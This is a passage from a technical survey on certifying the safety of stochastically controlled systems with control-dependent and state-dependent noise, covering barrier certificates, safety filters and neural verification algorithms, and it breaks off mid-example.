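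Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1976) named the limit in *The uncertainty threshold principle*. They showed that the infinite-horizon problem has no solution beyond a certain level of parameter uncertainty. *When multiplicative noise stymies control* (2016) explains that the principle covers random errors in both the growth factor a and the control gain b. If the error in a is independent of the error in b and has standard deviation s₀, it adds s₀² to the smallest factor.

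If the two errors come from the same source, the controller can use one to offset the other. Jia and colleagues model this case with one random parameter that disturbs both coefficients. Take x⁺ = (1.5 + 0.5w)x + (1 + w)u. With u = −x, the noise in the state term cancels half of the noise in the command term, and the expected value of x² is multiplied by 0.5, the smallest factor possible. With independent errors of the same sizes, the smallest factor would be 1.375.

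In systems with several states, the direction of the noise matters too. *Feedback Stabilizability for Stochastic Systems with State and Control Dependent Noise* (Willems and Willems, 1976) showed that for a single command in continuous time, the noise strength has a limit only if the command's error acts on an unstable mode of the system. One example has the equations of an inverted pendulum near its balance point, in suitable units. If the error is in the torque alone, with noise strength ρ, a controller can make the second moment shrink only if ρ² < ½. If the error instead acts on the angle and the angular velocity with equal and opposite strengths, it affects only the stable mode, and there is no limit. Willems and Willems also note that nonlinear controllers and controllers with memory don't raise the limit.

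These older results establish whether the second moment can shrink, but not how fast. By Jia and colleagues' definition, the fastest rate in the one-dimensional example is the square root of the smallest factor, so the root-mean-square state is multiplied by 0.67 per step at s = 0.5 and by 1.06 at s = 1. For larger systems there is generally no such formula, but their algorithm computes a controller and certified upper and lower bounds on the fastest rate. These bounds are also useful for safety because, when B is quadratic, the square of a linear controller's rate is the lower limit on the contraction factor in the contractive condition.

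The Itô and Stratonovich interpretations also differ more here than for ordinary state-dependent noise. For the system dx = (ax + bu) dt + su dW with a > 0, the limit is s² < b²/(2a) under Itô and s² < b²/(4a) under Stratonovich. With a neural network controller in one dimension, the Stratonovich correction to the drift is ½s²π(x)π′(x), so the drift depends on the network's slope as well as its output, and retraining the network changes the correction.

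### Safety beyond the second moment

The system can still be safe beyond the limit for x². At s = 1 and k = −0.75, each step multiplies the state by 0.75(1 − w). If w is Gaussian, the average of (x⁺)² is 1.125x², but the average of |x⁺| is only 0.875|x|. The barrier B = |x| therefore proves a safety probability of at least 0.9 for all time, starting from |x| ≤ 0.1. A typical path shrinks by 39 per cent per step.

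*Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) derives a limit, in bits, for every moment. For the second moment, the actuator's capacity is ½log₂(1 + b²/s²), which has the same form as the capacity of a noisy communication channel. The system can be stabilized if this capacity exceeds log₂|a|, which is 0.585 bits for a = 1.5. The capacity is 1.16 bits at s = 0.5, above this threshold, and 0.5 bits at s = 1, below it. Lower moments have higher capacities, and for every moment a linear controller does as well as any other.

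They also consider stability with certainty, which no controller can achieve for an unstable system if the actuator error is unbounded. Suppose instead that the true effect of a command always lies between b − e and b + e. With the gain −a/b, each step multiplies the state's magnitude by at most |a|e/b. For a = 1.5 and an error of at most 50 per cent, the state shrinks by at least a quarter at every step. Real motors have bounded errors, so modelling those errors as Gaussian can discard a guarantee that holds with certainty.

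### When pushing harder raises the risk

Suppose wind pushes a vehicle towards a wall at speed d, and the controller pushes it away at speed v with an error proportional to v. The distance to the wall, h, then follows

dh = (v − d) dt + sv dW.

If v is constant and greater than d, the probability of ever hitting the wall from a distance h₀ is exp(−2(v − d)h₀/(s²v²)). With d = 1, s = 0.3 and h₀ = 0.5, this gives the following risks.

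| Push v | Probability of ever hitting the wall |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.37 |

The safest constant command is v = 2d, however noisy the motor is. Varying v with the distance doesn't lower the risk further. The generator of exp(−h/(2s²d)) is zero when v = 2d and is never negative for any command, so no controller can reduce the risk below exp(−h₀/(2s²d)).

If the noise were constant, an unlimited push could bring the risk of hitting the wall to zero. Here the noise grows with the push, so it vanishes at the wall only if the push does too, and without any push the wind carries the vehicle into the wall.

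### Safety filters

Many systems run a controller designed for performance, such as a neural network, and correct its commands only when they are dangerous. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes the standard method, which is a safety filter. At each moment, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the closest command to the controller's that satisfies a barrier condition.

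Clark's condition, Ah ≥ −h, assumes a noise matrix that depends only on x. The command then appears only in the drift, so the condition is linear in u and the optimization is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) also uses a noise matrix that depends only on x.

Now let the noise be proportional to the command, so that dx = (f + gu) dt + sgu dW for a single command u. The generator becomes

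Ah = ∇h · (f + gu) + ½s²u² gᵀ∇²h g.

The second-derivative term is now quadratic in u. Its sign depends on how h curves in the direction g in which the command pushes.

If h curves downwards, the noise lowers the average margin, and the acceptable commands form an interval. An example is the system dx = (x + u) dt + su dW with the margin h = 1 − x², which is safe when |x| < 1. At x = 0.9, the condition is s²u² + 1.8u + 1.43 ≤ 0.

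| s | Acceptable commands |
|---|---|
| 0 | u ≤ −0.79 |
| 0.5 | −6.29 ≤ u ≤ −0.91 |
| 0.7 | −2.51 ≤ u ≤ −1.16 |
| 0.8 | None |

The noise raises the smallest acceptable push and also limits the largest. Above s = 0.753, no command satisfies the condition, even if the motor has unlimited power. A filter that ignores the command's noise would choose −0.79 in every row, which is too weak once s reaches 0.5.

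Replacing the noise with its worst case keeps the condition linear but makes the filter depend on the motor's maximum command. For s = 0.5 and commands of magnitude at most 2, the worst case is s²u² = 1, and the filter requires u ≤ −1.35. If the limit is 6, it requires u ≤ −5.79. A more powerful motor would therefore make the filter intervene much more strongly, although u = −0.91 satisfies the true condition in both cases.

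The quadratic condition is still convex, so a computer can also solve the problem reliably when there are several commands. *Advanced Safety Filter for Smooth Transient Operation* (2024) already uses a quadratically constrained program to protect a battery storage system. Its quadratic constraints represent input limits, but the optimization problem is of the same type.

If h curves upwards, the condition can be nonconvex and accept dangerous commands. Take dx = u dt + 0.5u dW with an obstacle at |x| ≤ 1 and the margin h = x² − 1. At x = 1.1, the condition is 0.25u² + 2.2u + 0.21 ≥ 0, which holds for u ≥ −0.10 and also for u ≤ −8.70. Commands in the second range steer the vehicle at the obstacle. They meet the condition because large errors occasionally throw the vehicle so far that the average of x² doesn't fall too fast. If the intended command is −6, the nearest acceptable command is −8.70,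 so the filter makes the vehicle hit the obstacle faster.

Here the condition no longer implies a useful probability bound, because the supermartingale argument requires a margin that is bounded above, and x² − 1 is not. The simplest fix is to drop the noise term wherever it helps satisfy the condition. That leaves 2.2u + 0.21 ≥ 0, a slightly stricter linear condition that excludes the second range.

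With several motors whose errors are independent, the noise term is a sum of one squared command per motor, each with its own curvature. The filter can keep the terms that lower the margin and drop those that raise it, which makes the problem convex again. If the motors share a source of error, such as a fluctuating supply voltage, the term also contains products of different commands. The filter must then use the eigenvalues of a matrix to separate harmful combinations from helpful ones. In discrete time, a convex barrier B avoids this difficulty if the next state is linear in the command for each value of the noise, because the average of B(x⁺) is then convex in u.

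### Training the controller with its certificate

In joint training, a program adjusts the controller and the barrier together until the certificate conditions hold. In the single-command system above, the derivative of the generator AB with respect to u is

∇B · g + s²u gᵀ∇²B g.

The first term decreases as the command grows in whichever direction lowers B. Under additive noise it is the only term, so the expected-growth condition does not penalise larger commands. With control-dependent noise and a B that curves upwards, the second term increases with the size of the command, and their sum is smallest at u = −(∇B · g)/(s² gᵀ∇²B g). Because the program also adjusts B, it can satisfy the condition by weakening the command or flattening the barrier. A flatter barrier allows stronger commands, but it may separate the initial states from the unsafe ones less clearly, which weakens the proved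 probability bound.

If the training model leaves u out of the noise, the program does not penalize large commands for the noise they add. It may return a gain like the −1.5 in the first example, which makes the true second moment grow when s = 0.8. The resulting certificate is valid only for the training model.

Published methods differ in whether they allow this dependence:

- The discrete-time method of Žikelić and colleagues learns the controller and the certificate together for dynamics f(x, u, ω), so the noise may depend on the command.
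- *Training with Hard Constraints* trains both networks in continuous time, but its noise matrix is g(x), which excludes control-dependent noise.
- *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* allows a noise matrix g(t, x, u), but takes the controller as given and trains only the certificate.

For a fixed controller, g(x, π(x)) is a function of x alone, so the theorem in *Training with Hard Constraints* still applies if that function is smooth enough. But during joint training, the noise matrix changes whenever the controller does, so the method would have to include the controller in its bounds on the second-derivative term as well as on the drift.

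Modelling many actuators also requires the cross terms that the generator in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* leaves out. For example, an off-centre thruster pushes a vehicle sideways and turns it, and the missing term grows with the square of the command.

Zhang, Zhu and Lin (2022), in *Neural Stochastic Control*, train a controller that acts only through the noise. Their system is dx = f(x) dt + [g(x) + u(x)] dW, and they use the stabilizing effect of multiplicative noise to bring the state to an equilibrium. In one version they train the controller together with a Lyapunov function. For f(x) = x log|x| with g = 0, they show that no linear controller u = kx works but u = 2x² does, so the result that linear controllers are as good as any other doesn't extend to nonlinear systems. Their method aims at stability rather than at avoiding unsafe states. They also compute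 the training loss only at sampled states, so a low loss doesn't prove that the stability conditions hold between those states.

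## How verification algorithms bound the expected value, and where they rely on additive noise

A verification algorithm divides the safe set into small cells and computes a bound on the expected growth that holds throughout each cell, so that it covers every safe state and not just the sampled ones. Five kinds of algorithm do this for systems with neural networks. Each has a step that relies on additive noise or gives a much looser bound without it. Some repairs to these steps appear in the papers, while the others, marked below as derivations, follow from the papers' proofs but aren't part of the published methods.

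### Linear bounds on the network

In 2022, Mazouz and colleagues introduced a method for a network f that models the whole feedback loop, controller included, with next state f(x) + w. It is still the polynomial option for general nonlinear systems in the 2026 toolbox by Mazouz and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Divide the safe set into cells.
2. In each cell, compute two linear functions of x that enclose f(x).
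3. Replace f(x) with a free variable y, which may take any value between the two linear functions.
4. Search for a polynomial B for which B(x) + β − E[B(y + w)] is nonnegative for every x in the cell and every allowed y.

The last step is a sum-of-squares search. The product (upper bound − y)(y − lower bound) is nonnegative exactly when y lies between its bounds, so the search can use it like the polynomial that describes the safe set.

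For step 2, the tool that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which passes a box of inputs through the network layer by layer and returns a box containing every possible output. The output box does not show how f(x) depends on x, so the method uses a slower program that works backwards from the output and returns bounds that still depend on x.

The difference between interval and linear bounds matters more when the noise is multiplicative. Take x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.3xw with B = x², on the cell from 0.9 to 1. The expected value of B falls by 0.1x², which is at least 0.081. Interval bounds put the mean of the next state at no more than 0.9, its standard deviation at no more than 0.3, and the current value of B at no less than 0.81. The resulting bound on the expected change is 0.81 + 0.09 − 0.81 = +0.09, so the check fails. It succeeds only if the right end of the cell is less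 than 5.4 per cent above the left end. Without the noise, this limit would be 11 per cent. Linear bounds are exact for this system, so they don't limit the cell width in this way.

Step 4 uses the assumption that the noise is additive. The moments of w are constants, so E[B(y + w)] is a polynomial in y alone. If the noise is instead G(x)w and the entries of GGᵀ are polynomials in x, the expectation is a polynomial in x and y, and the search still works. It becomes difficult when a network determines the size of the noise, as with a learned noise model.

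The repair derived here gives the noise scale its own free variable z, with its own linear bounds, so that E[B(y + zw)] is a polynomial in y and z. Unless B is convex, z needs a lower bound as well as an upper one. Mazouz and colleagues treat every sum-of-squares polynomial as convex when they design a corrective controller, but (x² − 1)² is a sum of squares and isn't convex. At y = 0, its expected value is 1 when z = 0 and 0.69 when z = 0.5, so assuming the largest z would understate the expected value. Their certificate theorem doesn't depend on convexity.

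The new variables enlarge the semidefinite program for each cell, and a verification run may involve thousands of cells. With four state variables and a barrier of degree 4, the matrix has 45 rows when the only variables are x and y. Adding four separate noise scales raises this to 91, and adding the ten entries of a full covariance matrix instead raises it to 190.

Using separate variables for the centre and the noise scale also loses the link between them. Take x⁺ = 1.5x + u(1 + 0.8w) at x = 1, and suppose the network's output u is known only to lie between −1.1 and −0.7. The centre 1.5 + u then lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and the noise scale 0.8|u| between 0.56 and 0.88. If the two vary independently, the largest expected score is 0.8² + 0.88² = 1.41, which is above the current score of 1. But the centre is largest at u = −0.7 and the noise scale at u = −1.1, so they cannot both reach their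 maximum at once. The true maximum is 0.95, so the expected score falls for every possible output.

When the dynamics are a known polynomial in x and u, and only the controller is a network, making u the free variable can avoid this loss. The expected score is then a polynomial in x and u. For four states and one command, with dynamics linear in both, the matrix has 21 rows, fewer than in the original additive method. This doesn't help when a network also models the physics, because the dynamics then have no polynomial formula.

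### Probabilities of moving between cells

A piecewise-constant barrier assigns a single score to each cell and 1 to the region outside the safe set. Its expected value is the sum of these scores, each weighted by the probability of moving to that cell or region. These probabilities depend on the starting point within the current cell, so the algorithm computes the minimum and maximum probability for each pair of cells. It then assumes the worst combination of probabilities within these ranges that adds up to 1.

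Suppose the present cell has score 0.1, a neighbouring cell has score 0.4, and the unsafe set has score 1. The next state is in the present cell with probability 0.6 to 0.8, in the neighbouring cell with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and in the unsafe set with probability at most 0.05. The expected score is highest when these probabilities are 0.65, 0.3 and 0.05, which gives 0.235. The toolbox by Mazouz and colleagues finds the cell scores by linear programming or gradient descent.

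The probability bounds are easy to compute when the noise is additive, Gaussian and independent in each coordinate. The probability of landing in a box is then a product of one-dimensional probabilities, each of which rises as the mean of the next state moves towards the middle of the box. Bounding this product therefore requires only the smallest and largest possible distances between the mean and the middle of the box in each coordinate.

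When the noise depends on the state, its standard deviation σ varies within the cell too, and the probability of landing in a given interval can rise and then fall as σ increases. This happens, for example, with the interval from 1 to 2 when the centre is 0.

| σ | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.12 |

Small noise rarely reaches the target interval, and large noise often overshoots it.

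*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2025) allows a Gaussian whose mean and variance both depend on the state and the command. Its method turns the grid into a finite model with interval-valued transition probabilities, then works backwards through time to bound the probability of reaching a target safely. The method doesn't compute a barrier, but it needs the same probability bounds as barrier methods, so its formulas are also useful for them.

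To find the least and greatest probability, they consider every mean in its range but only the smallest and largest variance. This is correct for the least probability, because the curve has no dip between its ends, but the greatest probability can occur at a variance between the two. If σ ranges from 0.5 to 3 in the example, the printed formula gives 0.12 when the true maximum is 0.16. The finite model then may not include the real system, and its guaranteed success probability may be too high. The error shrinks quickly as the cells get smaller, and is less than 0.001 if σ varies only from 1.4 to 1.55.

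The repair is simple to derive. For a mean outside the target interval, let a and b be the distances from the mean to the near and far ends. The probability peaks at

σ² = (b² − a²)/(2 ln(b/a)),

which gives σ = 1.47 in the example. The algorithm should take the mean nearest to the interval and evaluate the probability at this σ as well, if it lies within the cell's range. If the mean can lie inside the interval, the smallest σ gives the maximum for any fixed mean there. The extra cost is one more evaluation per pair of intervals.

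The toolbox by Mazouz and colleagues computes probability bounds only for additive noise, but it can also load bounds from a file. Bounds computed elsewhere for state-dependent noise should therefore work, because the theorem behind the search for B depends on the noise only through these bounds.

Noise that changes direction is a bigger obstacle, because Mathiesen and colleagues require the coordinates to be independent within each Gaussian. In the earlier vehicle example, gusts have a standard deviation of 2 along the vehicle's heading and 0.2 across it. At a heading of 45 degrees, the pushes in the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.98. Both are positive with probability 0.47, compared with 0.25 for independent pushes with the same variances. Mathiesen and colleagues note that a mixture of Gaussians with independent coordinates can approximate any distribution. However, a strongly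 correlated distribution may need many components, and a certificate would also have to account for the approximation error.

Independence also saves memory. With four state variables and 20 intervals along each axis, the grid has 160,000 cells. Storing bounds for every pair of cells takes about 51 billion numbers for each command. The method of Mathiesen and colleagues stores bounds for each coordinate separately, which takes about 26 million numbers. This saving doesn't depend on whether the noise is additive.

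Multiplicative noise can allow a guarantee for all time, but a piecewise-constant barrier loses this advantage. For x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.3xw, the barrier x² gives β = 0 and so a guarantee for all time. In any finite piecewise-constant barrier, the cell with the lowest value contains states other than the origin, and Gaussian noise can carry these states into the unsafe set. The expected value therefore rises above the lowest value unless that value is already 1, so β can't be zero for any useful barrier. Making the origin its own cell doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the lowest of the other cells. Smaller cells do reduce β. For a safe set of |x| < 1 and exact transition probabilities, β falls with the square of the cell width, and 200 equal cells are enough for β ≤ 0.001.

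### Dividing the noise into cells

If B is itself a neural network, its average over the noise has no formula. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, divide the noise as well as the state into cells. For each pair of cells, they compute a linear upper bound on the next score,

B(f(x) + w) ≤ ax + cw + d.

Averaging this over a noise cell requires only the cell's probability and the average of w inside it. For a standard normal w between 1 and 2, these are 0.136 and 1.38. The sum over all noise cells is a linear function of x. Subtracting a linear lower bound on B(x) and maximizing over the state cell, which is a small linear program, gives the β that the state cell requires. The algorithm starts with large cells, discards those that can't determine the worst case, and splits the rest.

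The method relies on additive noise in two places. The sum f(x) + w is linear in w, so the only conservativeness comes from bounding f and B. With multiplicative noise, the product xw isn't jointly linear in x and w. The paper notes that one can also bound such dynamics by linear functions of x and w on each pair of cells, "at the price of increased conservativeness".

For a noise term sxw on a state cell of width p and a noise cell of width q, a linear upper bound can be parallel to the product's tangent plane at the centre but must lie spq/4 above it. This extra looseness is about 0.004 for s = 0.3, p = 0.1 and q = 0.5. With B = x² near x = 1, it adds about 0.007 to the expected score, while the true decrease is about 0.1. Halving both widths reduces the looseness to a quarter. But with four independent noise sources, 16 noise cells per coordinate give 65,536 combinations, and the algorithm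 has to bound each one for every state cell.

The algorithms also rely on additive noise to limit the range of noise values they consider. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and a linear bound may not exist on an infinitely wide cell. The 2022 method works inside a bounded region X and sets B to zero outside it. With additive noise, any noise value larger than the width of X carries the state out of X, so the method can ignore it. With noise σ(x)w, the limit on w becomes the width of X divided by σ(x), which grows without bound as σ(x) approaches zero. Using a different limit for each state cell would solve this. Alternatively, one can cut w off at a fixed value such as ±5 everywhere, then add to the bound the probability of exceeding that value multiplied by the highest possible score.

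Setting B to zero outside X causes a more serious problem, because a jump straight out of X then gets the lowest possible score, even though Mathiesen and colleagues define leaving X as a failure. With small additive noise, such jumps are rare. Take the earlier system with σ(x)² = 0.01 + 0.09x² and the safe set |x| < 10, and let X be |x| ≤ 12. From x = 9, the next state is beyond 10 with probability 0.24 and beyond 12 with probability 0.07, so B would be zero for nearly a third of the failures in that step. With a constant σ of 1, the share would be about 0.2 per cent. Setting B to 1 outside X fixes the problem and keeps B bounded.

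### Grid checks with a Lipschitz constant

Žikelić and colleagues use a different algorithm for reach-avoid supermartingales. It alternates between a learner, which trains the controller and the certificate V as neural networks, and a verifier, which checks V on a grid. If the check fails, the verifier adds the failing points to the learner's training examples or makes the grid finer.

The verifier uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change with its input. Let L_π, L_f and L_V be the constants of the controller, the dynamics and the certificate. If the state moves by a distance τ, the command changes by at most L_πτ. The next state then changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and its score by at most Kτ, where

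K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1).

If the expected score at a grid point is lower than the present score by more than Kτ plus an allowance for how much the present score varies within the surrounding cell, the condition holds throughout that cell. Žikelić and colleagues cover this allowance by adding L_V to K. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) instead uses interval bound propagation to find the lowest present score in the cell, which is usually tighter. It also distinguishes points where the condition itself fails from points where only the stricter grid condition fails, and a finer grid can help only with the latter.

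Both methods allow dynamics of the form f(x, u, w), so in principle they cover state-dependent noise. But the Lipschitz constant L_f must hold for every value of the noise w. With additive noise, w cancels when we compare the next states from two starting points under the same w. For x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.3xw, where the noise multiplies the state, the two next states differ by |0.9 + 0.3w| times the original distance. If w is cut off at ±4, the worst case is L_f = 2.1. If w is Gaussian without a cut-off, no finite L_f exists, so the assumption that f is Lipschitz excludes this case.

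The worst case isn't necessary, because the condition concerns only the average score. Let L(w) be the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop for a given w. For any two states x and x′,

|E[V(f(x, w))] − E[V(f(x′, w))]| ≤ E|V(f(x, w)) − V(f(x′, w))| ≤ L_V · E[L(w)] · |x − x′|.

The average of L(w) can therefore replace its maximum. In the example, this average is 0.90, with or without the cut-off, so cells can be about 2.3 times as wide. If all four coordinates of a system had noise of this kind, the grid would need about a thirtieth as many cells. The gain is much smaller for a motor with a 5 per cent error, because the effect of a command is multiplied by at most 1.2 when w is cut off at ±4, and by 1.0 on average.

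This derivation requires V to be Lipschitz over every state the noise can reach. Capping V at 1/(1 − p), the value it must have on unsafe states, limits it outside the safe set without invalidating the proof.

The verifier still has to compute the expected score at each grid point. Both methods divide the noise into cells, use interval bound propagation to bound the highest score in each cell, and weight that bound by the cell's probability. A noise cell of width 0.5 spreads the next state over a range of 0.05 where σ = 0.1, but over 1.5 where σ = 3. The number of noise cells should therefore vary with the state when the noise is state-dependent.

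### Logarithmic certificates

To prove a probability of 0.9999, V has to rise from at most 1 on the initial states to at least 10,000 on the unsafe ones. This forces L_V to be large and the grid to be fine. Badings and colleagues train the logarithm of the certificate instead, which only has to rise from 0 to 9.2. The condition on the expected score becomes

log E[exp(V(x⁺))] ≤ V(x) − ε for some ε > 0.

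In one example with K = 20 and a cell where V is at least 5, the logarithmic check accepts cells more than 60 times as wide as those the direct check on exp(V) accepts. Badings and colleagues also tighten the Lipschitz bounds of the networks. A common method multiplies the largest possible amplification of each layer, even when these maximums can't occur together. For one small network, this gives a bound of 10. Weighting the neurons by their effect on the output lowers it to 6, and accounting for the partly linear behaviour of ReLU units lowers it to 4.

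The logarithmic form also suits multiplicative noise. For x⁺ = (0.9 + 0.3w)x, |x|³ shrinks on average. At |x| = 10, it has a slope of 300 as an ordinary certificate, but its logarithm, 3 log|x|, has a slope of only 0.3. The logarithmic certificate has to flatten near the origin, where log|x| has no lower bound, but it can do so inside a target.

However, the average of L(w) can't simply replace the maximum. The proof by Badings and colleagues applies the Lipschitz bound separately for each value of w, inside the exponential. The exponential gives more weight to large values of w, where the next state is also most sensitive to the starting point. For V = 5|x| near x = 0.4, the left-hand side of the condition changes at a rate of about 5.4 per unit of x. The average Lipschitz constant would give 4.5, which is too low, while the worst case with w cut off at ±4 gives 10.5.

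A valid repair, again a derivation, keeps the Lipschitz term inside the average. For each noise cell C, let P(C) be its probability, V_C the highest next score from the grid point, and K_C the largest value of L_V · L(w) in the cell. The verifier then checks that

log Σ P(C) exp(V_C + K_Cτ)

is less than the lowest value of V in the state cell. This uses the noise cells that the method already has, and needs only a separate K for each of them.

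Unbounded noise also has a tail that the noise cells don't cover. Capping exp(V) at 1/(1 − p) limits how much the tail can add to the average of exp(V), but the cap grows with p, the probability to be proved. For p = 0.9999 and a cut-off of ±4, the tail can add as much as 0.63, while the average has to stay below about 1 near initial states where V is close to zero. A cut-off of ±6 reduces that maximum to 0.00002.

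### Interval bounds on the generator

In continuous time, the verifier has to bound the generator AB over each cell. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* does this by interval bound propagation through the certificate and its first and second derivatives. If the bound in a cell isn't negative, the algorithm halves the cell along every dimension and checks the smaller cells. The paper reports that cells often have to be split, because the bounds on the generator are much looser than those on the certificate. In four dimensions, three rounds of splitting can turn one cell into 4,096.

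The method remains valid when the noise depends on the state, because it allows f and G to depend on the state and the command. But state-dependent noise makes the intervals wider. If G is constant, the algorithm only multiplies the interval for the second derivatives by the known entries of GGᵀ. If G varies, the algorithm multiplies the intervals for GGᵀ and the second derivatives as though their extremes could occur at the same state, even when one is large exactly where the other is small.

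For the geometric Brownian motion with a = 0.4 and σ = 1, take B = x^0.1. The drift contributes 0.04x^0.1 to the generator and the noise contributes −0.045x^0.1, so AB is negative for every positive x. On the cell from 1 to 1.1, however, the interval method gives an upper bound of +0.006, because it multiplies the largest x by the largest slope of B in the drift term, and the smallest x² by the weakest curvature in the noise term. The check succeeds only on cells whose right end is less than 4.2 per cent above the left end. Covering the range from 0.01 to 1 takes 114 cells if their widths grow in proportion to x, and about 2,400 if their widths are equal.

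A change of variable removes the problem in this case. With s = log x, the process becomes ds = (a − σ²/2) dt + σ dW, which has constant noise. The certificate becomes exp(0.1s), and the generator is −0.1 times its first derivative plus half its second derivative. Interval bounds on these two terms prove that the generator is negative for all x from 0.01 to 1, using a single cell. The same change also makes the noise additive in discrete time, where log|x⁺| = log|x| + log|0.9 + 0.3w|, though the noise is not Gaussian.

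A similar change of variable makes the noise constant in any one-dimensional system where the noise is never zero. The change of variable can't cover the origin when the noise is multiplicative, and in several dimensions it exists only for special noise matrices. When the controller's output determines the noise, the change of variable depends on the network, so every training step alters it.

Bounding the drift and noise terms separately gives a looser result when the command enters both f and G. For example, in the system dx = (0.5x + u) dt + 0.8u dW with B = x², the network's output at x = 1 might lie between −1.6 and −1.1. The drift term 1 + 2u is then at most −1.2 and the noise term 0.64u² is at most 1.64, so the separate bounds add up to +0.44. The drift term reaches its maximum at u = −1.1 and the noise term at u = −1.6, so the generator never reaches this bound, and its actual maximum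 is about −0.43.

The algorithm can get a tighter bound by bounding the sum as a whole instead of bounding each term separately. If B curves upwards in the directions in which the commands act, and f and G are linear in the command u, the generator is convex in u. Its maximum over a box of commands therefore occurs at a corner, so the algorithm can evaluate the whole expression at each corner and take the largest value. The box has two corners for one command and eight for three. The derivatives of B still vary over the state cell, so this removes only the looseness that comes from u.

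The algorithm could also include the cross terms that the paper's generator leaves out. The paper's formula for the network's second derivatives already gives the full matrix, but the algorithm keeps only the diagonal. For a four-dimensional system, including the other entries would mean bounding 10 distinct entries instead of 4.

Lipschitz constants can replace intervals in continuous time too. *Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function in Stochastic Environment* (Tayal, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a barrier h on a finite set of points while limiting the Lipschitz constants of the network, its first derivatives and the trace of its second derivatives. These limits extend the barrier condition from the training points to all the states between them, so the barrier needs no separate verification after training. The condition has Clark's form, Ah ≥ −κ(h) with an increasing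 function κ, and doesn't by itself guarantee safety with probability one.

Their noise matrix is constant, so the noise term can change only as fast as the second derivatives do. With noise σ(x) in one dimension, the term is ½σ²h″, and the product rule gives it a Lipschitz constant of at most

½(max σ² · L_h″ + max |h″| · L_σ²),

where L_h″ and L_σ² are the Lipschitz constants of h″ and σ². Training would therefore have to limit the size of the second derivatives as well as their rate of change. For control-dependent noise, L_σ² also depends on the slope of the controller, so the bound has to include the Lipschitz constant of that network too.

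## Computational experiments: what has been certified, and under which noise

Most continuous-time experiments that combine neural certificates with state-dependent noise come from two papers. Both use the same system, a geometric Brownian motion in two or more dimensions, with noise so weak that a hand-written certificate proves a higher probability than the published 95 per cent. The harder-looking systems in these papers, including a tilt-rotor aircraft, have constant noise.

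### Geometric Brownian motion in two to five dimensions

The benchmark first appeared in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*. The code published with that paper runs two experiments, this one and an inverted pendulum. *Training with Hard Constraints* repeats both and extends the first to more dimensions. In two dimensions, with the controller switched on, the system is

dx₁ = (−1.5x₁ + x₂) dt + 0.2x₁ dW₁,

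dx₂ = (−x₁ − 1.5x₂) dt + 0.2x₂ dW₂.

The state spirals towards the origin, and each coordinate has its own noise source. The domain runs from −100 to 100 in each coordinate. The system starts near (50, −50) and must have a 95 per cent probability of reaching the square |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 25 before it enters the strip x₁ ≤ −80.

The older method trains a certificate on sampled states and then checks it cell by cell. The newer method includes the cell-by-cell bounds in the training loss, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. *Training with Hard Constraints* reports these averages over five runs for both methods.

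| System | Older method: cells | Older method: time | Newer method: cells | Newer method: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 49,306 | 129 s | 9,227 | 423 s |
| Brownian, 2 dimensions | 92,911 | 54 s | 607 | 14 s |
| Brownian, 3 dimensions | out of memory | – | 7,319 | 11 min |
| Brownian, 4 dimensions | not run | – | 61,228 | 71 min |
| Brownian, 5 dimensions | not run | – | 342,208 | 32 h |

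In two dimensions, the newer method needs about 150 times fewer cells than the older one. In three dimensions, the older method ran out of memory after reaching 434,186 cells. On the pendulum, the newer method also uses fewer cells but takes three times as long. The computation it needs still rises steeply with dimension, even though the certificates in four and five dimensions are smaller networks than those in two and three.

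In all the Brownian rows, the controller is the fixed rule u = −x, not a neural network. Only one experiment in the paper combines a neural network controller with state-dependent noise. It uses the same two-dimensional noise but moves the target to 20 ≤ x₁ ≤ 40, |x₂| ≤ 25, which excludes the origin. Without control, the state would spiral past the target and settle at the origin, where the noise vanishes and can't move it. The controller, which has a single hidden layer of 16 units, therefore has to keep acting to hold the state in the target. Joint training produced the controller and a valid 95 per cent certificate in 342 seconds, with 1,681 cells.

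Xue's theorem, which guarantees a polynomial certificate when the system is safe enough, does not cover these systems either. It requires noise in every direction at every point outside the target, but at (50, 0), for example, the noise acts only on x₁. The certificates exist anyway, so the condition is stricter than necessary in these cases.

### How hard the benchmark is

For the score |x|² = x₁² + x₂², the coupling between the coordinates cancels. The drift contributes −3|x|² to the generator and the noise contributes +0.04|x|², so the noise offsets just over 1 per cent of the decay. The score would still fall on average if the noise coefficient were 1.7 instead of 0.2.

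That alone doesn't make the benchmark easy, because |x|² proves very little here. The farthest initial state, (55, −55), is 77.8 from the origin, and the nearest point of the unsafe strip is 80 away. The score barely rises between them, and the proved probability is 1 − (77.8/80)², or about 5 per cent. A higher power separates them better, and the noise limits how high the power can go. The generator of |x|^q is at most

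q(−1.5 + 0.02(q − 1))|x|^q,

with equality on the axes, where the noise points straight outwards. It is negative for q < 76. As q approaches 76, the proved probability approaches 1 − (77.8/80)^76, which is 88 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take a power of about 107, which the noise rules out.

So a neural certificate that proves 95 per cent has to do something a power of the distance can't. It doesn't have to do much, though. The initial states all have x₁ positive and x₂ negative, and a tilted ellipse can take advantage of that. Let

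Q(x) = x₁² + 0.6x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂².

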